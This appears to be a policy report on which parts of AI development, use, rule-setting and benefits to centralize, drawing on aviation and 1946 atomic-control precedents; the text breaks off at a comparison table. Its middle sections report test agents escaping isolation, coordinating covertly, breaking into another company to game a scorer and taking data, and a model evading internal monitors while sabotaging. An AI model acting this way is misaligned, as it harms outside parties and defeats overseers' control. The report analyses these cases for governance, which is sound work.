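# Centralizing AI oversight without centralizing AI development and use

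## What exactly can be centralized in AI?

In debates about how to govern artificial intelligence (AI), centralization means placing some part of the technology, or of the power over it, with one organization or a very few. Some researchers and officials favour it because they expect advanced AI to be dangerous, and a danger is easier to watch in one place than in fifty. Others oppose it because whoever ran that place would hold great power over everyone else. Centralization involves at least four choices, though both camps often treat it as one. Governments have made comparable choices separately in older industries.

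In aviation, for example, the American regulator grounds aircraft but builds none of them. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025) records that after the left engine of a Boeing MD-11 detached during takeoff, the agency barred every aircraft of that model from flying until it had passed an inspection and undergone any repairs. The FAA issued that emergency order on November 8, 2025. The agency can also ground an aircraft without knowing how to fix it. In October 2026, it grounded the Elixir, a light aircraft new to American flight schools, after a fatal accident on a production flight. AVweb's *FAA Grounds Elixir Aircraft Following Fatal Accident* reports that investigators were still looking for the cause, and that no approved inspection or modification yet existed that would let the aircraft fly again.

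The Soviet Union centralized aircraft production itself. From 1946, its Ministry of Aviation Industry oversaw the work, and no private manufacturer competed with it. Either government could ground an unsafe aircraft, so wanting that power is not by itself a reason to make the state the only manufacturer. It is less obvious whether the same reasoning applies to AI, because an aircraft endangers few people until it flies, while an AI system might do harm inside the company that trained it.

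### Four things and a test

The things that can sit in few hands or many are these:

- Development: the building of AI capability, which covers research and every kind of training. The relevant count is of organizations able to train a system near the best of its time. One of them excludes the rest if a law, or a hold on the necessary chips, lets it stop the others from training.
- Deployment and use: making an AI system available and putting it to work, whether for customers or inside the developer. Here there are two counts, of those who offer the service and of those who decide what tasks it performs. Exclusion means the ability to cut off someone else's access.
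- Rule-setting authority: the power to decide what developers and users may do, and to enforce it. The count is of bodies whose rules bind, and one body excludes the others if its rules cancel theirs.
- Benefits: the income, services and scientific results that AI yields, as distinct from control over it. The count is of people who receive them, and exclusion is the ability to withhold them.

For each item, two questions matter: how many independent actors hold it, and whether one of them could exclude the rest. The count alone is misleading. If ten thousand firms sell services built on one company's AI system, that company can end any of their businesses by withdrawing the system. With only five developers, each with its own chips and staff, none can stop another from training, and a sixth may enter if it finds the money.

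A company and a ministry that always act together count as one actor rather than two independent ones, whatever their legal forms. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research group Forethought, discusses how having fewer projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work) would make each project and the government less independent of each other. A government has limited attention (there is only one President), so it would have closer ties to each project if there were fewer of them.

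Deployment also differs from rule-setting, although a developer's terms of use resemble rules. Those terms bind only the developer's own customers, who can switch to a rival if one exists, while rule-setting authority binds people whether or not they deal with the body that holds it. This authority ranges from the power only to refuse an activity to the power to direct what developers build.

Concentration alone does not establish danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor widely diffused access is automatically safe. The outcome depends on whether people can contest decisions and hold the powerful to account, so anyone who predicts catastrophe from concentration should explain why those checks would fail.

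### Earlier divisions

The closest published precedent for this scheme is a classification of what people mean by "democratizing" AI. Elizabeth Seger's blog post *What Do We Mean When We Talk About "AI Democratization"?* describes a surge in the term's use, including by companies such as Stability AI, Meta and Microsoft, by 2023. *Democratising AI* (2023), the paper by Seger and her co-authors that the post discusses, distinguishes four meanings. Democratizing use means making AI easier for people to use, and democratizing development means letting a wider range of people help build it. Democratizing profits means spreading the money from AI more widely, though the blog post uses the broader term "benefits". Democratizing governance means bringing more of the people affected, and democratic procedure, into decisions about AI.

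These goals can conflict. If the public prefers to restrict access to some kind of AI system, following that preference makes governance more democratic but development less so. *Democratising AI* therefore puts governance first, because someone has to settle the trade-offs among the other three goals. A company that settles them alone does little to democratize AI by giving its system away.

Seger and her co-authors describe goals, each of which means involving more people. Concentration describes where something sits, and the designers of a safety regime may want to shift it in either direction. The larger difference is in governance. An agency that answers to an elected legislature, consults widely and publishes its reasons may be thoroughly democratic and still be the only body in the country with the power to forbid the training of an AI system. Rule-setting authority, as defined above,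 covers only who can bind whom. Deployment and use is also broader than public access, because it includes what developers do with their own systems before anyone else has them.

The forum essay *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”* separates development, the provision of services, and control over what AI systems are told to do, and argues that each can vary without the others. Two people can therefore disagree about whether AI is concentrated and both be right, if one is thinking of developers and the other of users. The essay leaves out rule-making and benefits, but its distinction between serving a system and directing it is useful, so this report counts the two separately under deployment and use. Its argument about risk is less convincing. It holds that a single misaligned AI acting everywhere toward one goal would require concentrated control, so this outcome is less likely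 in a world where many users direct their own systems. That is true only to the extent that users' instructions govern what the system does. If a system had a hidden disposition, every copy would have it, however many people were giving instructions.

Studies of expert opinion can also combine these different kinds of centralization. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, has a single risk category called "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". One respondent illustrated it with three large companies that sell data to a government, which then uses the data for surveillance. That worry is about control and would remain even if the companies shared all the proceeds. Another respondent pointed to the gap in AI resources between the global north and south, which is largely about who can build and use the technology. An expert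 who fears monopoly but expects the gains to spread widely cannot express that view through one combined category.

A country can also be strong in some of the four and weak in others. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) extended to countries the distinction between developers, who build general-purpose models, and deployers, who adapt them for particular uses. A deployer state may have millions of users and full authority over what happens on its territory but train no leading system of its own.

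### How a frontier model comes about

A model is a trained AI system, and a frontier model is among the most generally capable of its time. Controls can apply at several stages of its development, so the order of those stages matters.

Developing an AI model begins with computing power, or compute. The developer buys or rents specialized chips, which only a handful of companies make, as Aguirre (2025) notes in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay that urges governments not to allow AGI. In pre-training, the long first phase, the developer uses the chips to process an enormous body of text and other data. For a language model, the task is mostly to predict the next fragment of text. A score called the loss measures how far off each prediction was, and an automatic procedure then slightly adjusts the model's weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers, to reduce the loss. Anyone with the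 weights and enough compute can run the model without repeating the training.

No one can yet tell from a model's weights what it will do. Aguirre compares the attempt to discerning thoughts by peering inside a brain. In aviation, by contrast, an inspector can look for a crack in a pylon.

The next stage of development is post-training, in which the developer trains the model further on worked examples, people's ratings of its answers, and problems whose solutions a computer can check. This turns a predictor of text into something that follows instructions, declines certain requests and carries out long tasks.

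A developer's own staff use a model, often well before any customer sees it, for tasks such as writing code and running experiments for its successor. This internal use belongs under deployment and use even though the model hasn't been released. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) treats it as a separate point of control and recommends that a project's board approve limits on how much authority AI systems may have as they speed up research.

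Release comes last and takes two main forms. A developer can keep the weights on its own or its partners' machines and let customers send requests over the internet, so it can still refuse a customer or withdraw the model. Or it can publish the weights, after which anyone with enough hardware can run the model and train it further, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in operations (FLOP), above which a rule applies. Legislators use computation because a rule about training has to apply before anyone knows what the finished model can do, and developers can estimate computation in advance. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, covers only developers who train models above 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A chip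 capable of 10^15 operations a second that achieves 40 percent of that in practice would need about 7,900 years to reach this threshold, and 100,000 such chips would need about 29 days. Few organizations have that much hardware, so the threshold exempts small developers. Computation is still only a proxy for capability, since better methods can yield the same capability from less computation.

Computation thresholds can support very different rules. A developer that crosses the FRONTIER Act's threshold takes on duties but may continue. Aguirre wants hard limits on the computation used to train a model and on the computation used to run it, which nobody may exceed. Neither rule requires the government to train models.

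### The American position in late 2026

American frontier AI development is concentrated in a few companies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an oligopoly of five and attributes it to the computation that frontier work requires. The exact number depends on where one draws the frontier, but it is a handful on any reasonable count. Expense, rather than any authority, keeps newcomers out. None of the companies can legally forbid another's training run, and no statute reserves the field to them. This differs from a development monopoly, in which only one project may lawfully train models above some level, as several plans for a single AGI project propose.

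Use is widely dispersed, since more than a billion people around the world use these companies' products and each decides what to ask for. Provision is much more concentrated, because the developers choose whom to serve and on what terms. Internal use is more concentrated still, because only the developer has its newest model before release. Congress has begun to notice internal use. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a reworked version of the FRONTIER Act would require developers to disclose recursive self-improvement and submit to audits of it. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to create further AI models while people do little of the work.

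Rule-setting authority is the hardest to grade. Executive Order 14110 required companies training large models to share safety test results with the government. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* calls it the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier development. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and Congress has not enacted a replacement. The Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force on November 5, 2026. Its main job is to coordinate the department's investigations and enforcement priorities, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, and it does not license training. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for frontier safety bills. The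 law firm considers the bills' scope and timing uncertain with a Republican in the White House.

The states have filled part of the gap. According to Broadband Breakfast, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. With many governments now setting rules, the current dispute is over whether federal authority may override state law, which American lawyers call preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December an executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that none of the main federal attempts at preemption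 in the past year has been a statute. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have barred new state obligations on developers in three areas, including third-party audits, but its Democratic co-author now proposes letting stricter state laws stand.

The trade group represents many competing technology companies, and its president wants one national standard, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The group is asking for concentrated rule-setting over a dispersed industry, and it rightly sees no contradiction in that.

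The federal government has considerably firmer authority over foreign AI developers than over domestic ones. The Commerce Department decides which Chinese companies may buy advanced American chips, and on November 16 it issued an interim rule against renting restricted chips through data centers abroad, according to Lau and colleagues. The government can therefore keep a Chinese lab from getting the hardware it needs, but no comparable statute lets it decide whether a Californian lab may begin a training run.

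AI services reach the many people who use the products, often at no charge, but the income goes mostly to the companies' owners. The public has no special claim on that income beyond ordinary taxes. Broadband Breakfast cites a CCIA estimate that preempting state laws would speed adoption and bring in about $561 billion in extra federal tax revenue through 2035, though the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The evidence on wider economic gains is unsettled, and one expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* called the productivity and labour data so far inconclusive. No federal AI law stops owners from keeping the profits or developers from withholding a service.

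The same questions apply to any proposal for governing AI. An empty cell marks a choice that its author has yet to make.

| Development | Deployment and use | Rule-setting authority | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent holders: | Independent holders: | Independent holders: | Independent holders: |
| Could one exclude the rest? | Could one exclude the rest? | Could one exclude the rest? | Could one exclude the rest? |

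## Which stage of a model's life must be controlled for which risk?

A regulator can intervene when a developer trains a model, when the developer's staff start using it, when the developer releases it, or while the public uses it. Earlier rules restrict more, because a limit on training affects everything anyone might later do with the model, while a rule about one kind of use leaves other uses alone. For each risk, it therefore helps to find the latest stage at which control still works, since intervening earlier restricts people more than the risk requires. It also matters which developers the rules cover, because a single developer outside them can cause some harms even if every other developer complies.

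### Five risks

Customers may misuse a model, for example to break into computers or to work on a biological weapon. The developer can block misuse at each request if it keeps the weights, but it loses that control once it publishes them. A ban on training would also prevent misuse, but it would stop defenders from using the same skills to find and repair software flaws. A single developer outside the oversight system is enough to allow misuse if its model is good enough for the purpose, because customers whom other developers refuse can go to it.

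That fifth developer may be small. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) examines how the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, applies to ESM3, a biology model. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to reduce risks such as easier access to bioweapons, typically by restricting who can use the model. ESM3 seems to fall outside that category, so its developer would not have this obligation.

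Theft of the weights leaves less time to act. Release permits and terms of use don't stop a thief, and nobody can recall a stolen copy. Because a half-trained model may already be worth stealing, security has to be in place during training. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model it released that September, lists encryption of checkpoints, the copies of the weights that a developer saves during training. A single careless developer is enough to create this risk, since a thief can pick the easiest target among companies with models of similar strength, though a developer far behind the frontier has little worth stealing.

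Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they fail to stop it in time. The system needs some way to act, such as running code or reaching a network, and it often has more ways to act inside the company that built it than outside. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and internal systems that can change experimental code or launch training runs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, considers a company that automates its AI research with a system that secretly pursues its own goals. The system could gather access and resources through that work without anyone noticing.

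For this risk, control has to begin before the system gets tools and permissions. Release is too late, because a system can get them during training, when developers let agents attempt tasks with real software. A single developer outside the controls is enough to create the risk, since its system's actions can affect people who never dealt with the company.

The people who run a system might also use it to seize power. Stix and colleagues argue that very fast AI progress inside one company could let it accumulate power undetected and disrupt democratic institutions. They also expect companies to hold back releases to keep a competitive advantage, in which case a rule that starts at release would never apply. Control therefore has to begin during internal use, while others can still resist, and has to cover who may instruct the system, for what purposes, and who can see the records. Stix and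 colleagues recommend tiered access for staff and a board to oversee internal deployment. These arguments rest on scenarios, not observed cases. A single developer outside the rules would be enough to create this risk if it were far ahead, but would find it harder to seize power if rivals had equally capable systems. The same holds for a government that runs its own systems, and Stix and colleagues note that many of their concerns would remain if companies merged into a state project.

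Slow social harm builds up across millions of users, for instance if people lose skills they no longer practise or come to depend on AI for company. No test before release can measure it, because it depends on how many people use the model and what they use it for. Controls can start once the public is using the model, and legislators can tighten them as evidence comes in. A rule about training would be a poor substitute, since the same model writes a pupil's essay and helps the teacher mark it. A small developer that the rules don't cover adds little to the total harm, though a very popular one could add a good deal.

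Some of this harm can come from models the public never uses directly. Kwon and Casper quote Elon Musk's statement that Grok, his company xAI's model, would read every post and watch every video to match users with content. Users see only the resulting feed, so a rule against harmful feeds would have to apply to the feed, whether or not the model had been released.

| Risk | Latest stage at which control works | Why control elsewhere fails | Is one uncovered developer enough? |
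|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by customers | Each request, if the developer keeps the weights; otherwise the decision to publish them | A training ban also stops defenders; after publication nobody can refuse a request | Yes, if its model is capable enough |
| Theft of weights | Training, from the first copy worth stealing | Release rules don't bind a thief, and nobody can recall the copy | Yes, if its model is near the frontier |
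| Loss of control | Before the system can act through tools, often during training | The system can do harm before any release | Yes |
| Seizure of power by those who run it | Internal use, while others can still resist | Those in charge need not release anything | Yes, if it is far ahead |
| Slow social harm | Public use, under rules that legislators can revise | Tests before release cannot show the effects of mass use | Rarely, unless it has a large share of users |

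### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, running code and using tools. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company wanted to know how well several models could exploit security flaws, partly to decide what safeguards a public version would need. It therefore ran them with fewer safeguards than its products have.

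The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software with a known weakness. The agent must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, as proof of success. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible because of an oversight in the test's design. Agents stuck on such tasks rarely gave up. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

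OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, without internet access, but many found a way to get online and a way to leave messages for others through a shared internal service. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the improvised message board. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

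Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving their tasks, but they inferred from the test's published paper that an automated scorer would check how each agent had obtained its flag. METR concludes that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The inference was wrong because OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the break-in gained the agents nothing. METR based its account on the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, so the counts are more reliable than the account of motive.

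The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule requiring official approval before release to customers would not have applied to it. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models, also took part by reproducing one of the exploits and copying some private data into a public dataset. A release permit for Sol would have concerned the version that customers use, with its safeguards on. In later tests, OpenAI found that the standard ChatGPT set-up could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

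Even an inspection just before internal use would have been late, because an agent first messaged others on May 12, during a training run. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs and failed to act on others. The staff who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not know what the agents' messages meant and restarted the tests. OpenAI already used software to monitor models' written reasoning on many training runs, but not on these tests. The company says that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but METR did not check that claim.

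The table is right to put control of this risk before release, but the incident suggests taking "before the system can act" strictly, so that control covers training and testing too. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at Sol's level or above uses tools in either stage. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The damage in July was limited. The agents took a small amount of private data, and OpenAI stopped the runs once it understood what was happening. But the damage fell on another company, which had no opportunity to buy or refuse the model.

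### Restricting access to Astra

Two months later, OpenAI had a problem that it could largely handle at release. GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

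When OpenAI released Astra on September 3, only a small group of testers received its most advanced cyber capabilities, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. OpenAI planned to admit more defenders later. Other customers get a model that declines advanced cyber work. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of prompts designed to get around its refusals, compared with 59 percent for Sol, and further filters catch some of what gets through. A developer can therefore offer the same model to different customers on different terms, as long as it holds the weights.

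No law required OpenAI to draw the line where it did, and the company has a commercial interest in moving it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards sales of AI for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to soon match the capabilities its agents showed in July. Once somebody publishes the weights of such a model, an attacker whom OpenAI refuses can use that model instead.

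Access limits also do not address unauthorized actions by the model itself. *Path to Astra* separates these from attacks by malicious customers and notes that they could also occur during internal development. To address this risk, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, isolated its research systems more strictly and required models to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use. It also built a test modelled on the July incident, without its products' safeguards. In this test, Sol tried to reach off-limits systems in 56 percent of runs, and Astra in none.

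That is encouraging, although the developer was testing its own model. But the *Safety overview* also reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers instructed Astra to sabotage certain tasks, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors. The kind of monitoring that would have caught the July agents may therefore work less well on their successors.

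### Laws that begin at release

Much AI law borrows from product safety law, where a manufacturer's duties begin at the point of sale. AI developers use their models well before releasing them. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before its release, and *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites a 2026 METR estimate that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. Whether a law covers this period can depend on what it means by "deploy". Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that, in most of them, the word could mean more than public or commercial release.

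The EU's AI Act covers companies that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the market, and companies that put AI systems into service. A system here means a model together with the software and tools that let it do things. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union", which seems to describe a developer that gives its European staff a new internal tool. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, makes the Act sound clearer than it is by describing it as rules for AI systems and general-purpose models placed on the EU market.

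For a model on its own, the Act mentions only placing it on the market. But a recital, one of the explanatory passages that precede a European law's articles, treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Staff can do little with a model that has no tools, so on this reading most internal use in Europe would fall under the Act. The recital exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo leans towards thinking the Act covers internal use but calls the question open. The Act also exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, though Kwon and Casper argue that speeding up the development of commercial models should not count as scientific research.

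The Act does not apply to research, testing or development that takes place before market release or putting into service. This wording remains in the consolidated text that the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) published after the July 2026 amendments. On a plain reading, it exempts OpenAI's test of its unreleased research model. Sol is a harder case, because a developer's duties for a model on the European market last for the model's whole life. Tech Policy Press nonetheless presented the incident as an example of the systemic risk the Act's designers had in mind.

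The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over such models on August 2, within weeks of the breach. It can demand documents, evaluate models and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. The Next Web reported that the responsible unit had 36 staff. For a system used only internally, they would mostly see a high-level description of the developer's safety procedures, because developers don't have to submit the detailed report on a model until they place the model on the market.

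California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require large developers to publish reports when they release a model, and also to assess catastrophic risks from internal use. Developers must send regulators a confidential summary of these assessments every quarter and review the assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, though neither statute defines "extensively". They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state if people are in imminent danger. A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the government request a developer's code and weights, but its ban on deployment without compliance would apply only when the developer makes a model available outside the company.

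Regulators still have no independent way to check the summaries. Outsiders can't see an internal model, so it draws none of the complaints, press coverage or outside research that a public one does. A regulator with the power to demand a model's weights must first know that the model exists, and New York's register will identify developers but not their internal systems. Developers also decide which changes to a model are important enough to disclose, so a long series of small changes may never trigger a report. The July agents' behaviour began ten weeks before OpenAI's alarm on July 19. A quarterly summary at the end of June could have included only what the company's managers understood by then, and they did not yet understand the messages.

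### Regulating the developer

If the danger can arise in training, testing or internal use, a rule that applies to one model at one moment will often miss it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating the company instead, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The rules would apply to a developer once its yearly spending on AI research or computing passed a certain level. Its duties could then cover all its relevant activities, including how it guards its technical secrets and whether it watches for sabotage by insiders. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier. American law already regulates financial and insurance companies this way because their risky products change quickly.

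They mainly criticize model-based regulation, which usually applies above a compute threshold. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, set the threshold at 10^26 training operations. That same month OpenAI introduced o1, which improved through a different kind of training and extra computation on each answer. The bill would almost certainly not have covered a smaller version, o1-mini, even though it beat many frontier models at coding. Operations are also hard to count, because legislators have to decide whether to include failed training runs or the computation that produced artificial training data. If a covered model generates a more efficient design and the developer uses that design to train a small successor, someone has to decide whether the successor is also covered.

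The other rival approach is use-based regulation, whose supporters want to let developers experiment freely and have the law address what people do with the results. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that such rules can be just as burdensome, since every business that adopts AI has to comply, which discourages development. They cite the EU Act and the state bills that followed it. For loss of control, a more important weakness is that in July there was no customer for a use-based rule to bind. An entity-based law could have covered OpenAI in May, before anyone had counted the research model's operations or settled whether a test counts as deployment.

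The proposal also has gaps. Spending, like computation, is a proxy, and the argument about o1-mini partly applies to it too. If better methods produce dangerous capabilities with less computation, they may eventually do so on a smaller budget, in a company below the spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave aside narrow, single-purpose systems, and an entity-based regime could miss a specialized biology model such as ESM3, as the European regime seems to. Supporters of use-based rules can fairly object that the regime burdens a company before it has harmed anyone. Kwon and Casper's work also suggests a practical difficulty, since a regulator can know which companies to regulate without knowing what they are running.

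These objections are reasons not to rely on the entity trigger alone, and its proposers don't recommend doing so. They would keep rules about models and uses, but in a smaller role. The five risks seem to need different kinds of rule. Theft, loss of control and seizure of power arise from how a developer conducts itself, so an entity-based rule suits them. For misuse, legislators also need a rule based on what a model can do, so that it covers a capable model from a small company. Slow social harm mainly needs rules about use.

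### Every developer, or only one?

For most of these risks, one capable developer outside the rules can be enough to cause the harm. The rules therefore have to cover every developer whose models could do so, including small specialized ones and any that a government runs. This requires the authority to set rules for all of them, but it doesn't require merging them. When the FAA grounded the MD-11, its order bound everyone who flew the aircraft, and the airlines remained separate companies.

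Advocates of a development monopoly must also show that no authority could enforce such rules on several developers. The July incident doesn't show this. One company's agents caused the breach without any rival's involvement, and that company already had monitoring software but had not turned it on for the test. If OpenAI had been the only developer in the country and had run the same test, Hugging Face would have been no safer. A national monopoly would also leave the largest gap in coverage open, because developers abroad would be no more subject to American rules than before.

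## Can inspection work without owning the dangerous activity?

The claim that nobody can police a dangerous technology while rivals keep developing it predates AI. In January 1946 the United Nations created a commission to propose international controls on atomic energy. The US Secretary of State appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare the American position. The committee relied on five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company. One of the five was Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs.

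The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, makes the strongest historical case for joining oversight to development. The State Department published it in March 1946 as a basis for discussion, not as official policy. Its consultants had set out to design an inspection system, but they concluded unanimously that inspection alone could not provide security.

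### The case against inspection alone

Less than one percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share, and reactors turn some of the remaining uranium into plutonium. Enriched uranium and plutonium can each be used in a power station or a bomb. If a treaty banned bombs but let each country keep its own mines, reactors and enrichment plants, a lawful programme and an unlawful one would look alike for most of their development.

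Inspectors would therefore have to judge what each plant was for. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, the main type of enrichment plant at the time. Those inspectors would have to question people of every rank and keep track of scientists, perhaps even students. The consultants expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone. They also thought suspicion would breed more suspicion, because a country that doubts its neighbour's good faith has a reason to start its own secret programme, however skilled the inspectors are.

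*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also raised a concern about who the inspectors would be. An inspector can't look for a process whose principle he has never heard of, and a cheating operator will hide exactly the discoveries that make cheating possible. The agency would therefore need to know at least as much as the people it watched, but able scientists would not stay in a job that consisted of auditing and searching for bad faith. The enrichment plants of 1946 were easy to find because they were enormous and used vast amounts of power, but the report warned that plants might not always need to be so large. An agency that did no research of its own might be the last to learn of a smaller design.

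The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would control the world's uranium and thorium, do all the mining, and run every enrichment plant and every reactor that made bomb material in quantity. It alone would do research on atomic explosives. Inspection would be much simpler because a uranium mine opened by anyone else would be illegal, whatever its owner planned to do with the ore. The mine's existence would be a warning in itself, and nobody would need to prove intent.

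The scheme gives a clear warning mainly because nobody else may mine. A treaty that banned uranium mining outright would give the same warning without any Authority. Ownership becomes necessary only if the dangerous activity has to continue, because whoever carries it out might misuse a lawful plant. The consultants wanted it to continue for electric power and medical isotopes, and they wanted the Authority's staff to learn from doing it.

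### What the plan left to nations

Even so, the consultants rejected a complete monopoly because they thought it would be hard to live under and might undermine public support for the security measures. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* classifies an activity as dangerous if it helps to solve one of three problems in making a bomb: obtaining the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality, or building the weapon. Nations and companies could do the rest, some of it under licence. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors and eventually operate certain power stations.

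Those power stations would burn "denatured" material, which the Authority would have contaminated to make it unsuitable for bombs. Reversing this would take a large, conspicuous plant. The consultants estimated that each kilowatt from safe reactors would require about one kilowatt from the Authority's dangerous ones, so competitors could supply roughly half of all atomic power. The Authority could hand over its half at the plant gate and let each country decide how to distribute and use it.

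*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* concedes that the Authority, which would operate all the dangerous plants, could not defend a plant against the country in which it stood. The report therefore proposes spreading plants and stockpiles among nations, so that a government that seized those on its territory would gain no lasting advantage over the others. It estimates that such a government would need a year or more after the seizure to have enough weapons to affect a war.

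Under this plan, one body would have controlled dangerous development and set the rules for the rest, while much of the use and the benefits stayed dispersed. The plan's weak point was the line between dangerous work and the rest. The consultants expected new discoveries to move that line and told the Authority to review it, but they relied heavily on denaturing, and no one ever found a practical method for plutonium.

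### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet refusal

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the UN commission on June 14, 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) kept the Authority but weakened its control over mining. The Authority would hold "dominion" over uranium, in a form that could vary by deposit, a change mining executives had wanted. Baruch also doubted denaturing and told the commission that the public had overestimated it.

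His main addition was a set of penalties, fixed in the treaty, for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. He also wanted no country to be able to veto the penalties in the Security Council. The consultants' plan was designed to warn other nations of a violation and left the response to them.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later by proposing the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out supervision afterwards. He defended the veto, and later called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". The Soviet Union eventually offered periodic inspection of declared plants, but no permanently stationed inspectors and almost no provision for hidden plants. Ten of the commission's twelve members approved a version of the American plan that December,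 and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The talks lapsed in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet test.

The Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan doesn't show that international ownership would have failed, or that a milder plan would have succeeded. Soviet papers collected in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* indicate that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but may not have thought an agreement was possible or desirable.

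By 1950 the plan's technical premises had also weakened. Sumner Pike described the changes in a letter to Acheson, published in the State Department's historical series as *The Acting Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission (Pike)*. The Soviet Union had the bomb, the United States had large stocks of bomb material, and atomic power was arriving more slowly than hoped. Pike noted that this delay might affect how much weight an international authority should give to development relative to control.

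### Inspectors who own nothing

Governments eventually built the kind of system the consultants had rejected. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, helps countries use nuclear energy and checks that they don't divert it to weapons, but states and companies own the plants. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons.

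Inspection works much like an audit. A government declares how much nuclear material it holds and where. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers, install cameras, and check whether the amount missing could be enough for a bomb. The IAEA sets that threshold at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. A few hundred inspectors cover the whole world this way, about as many as the 1946 estimate gave for one plant.

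| | Acheson-Lilienthal plan | Baruch Plan | IAEA and NPT |
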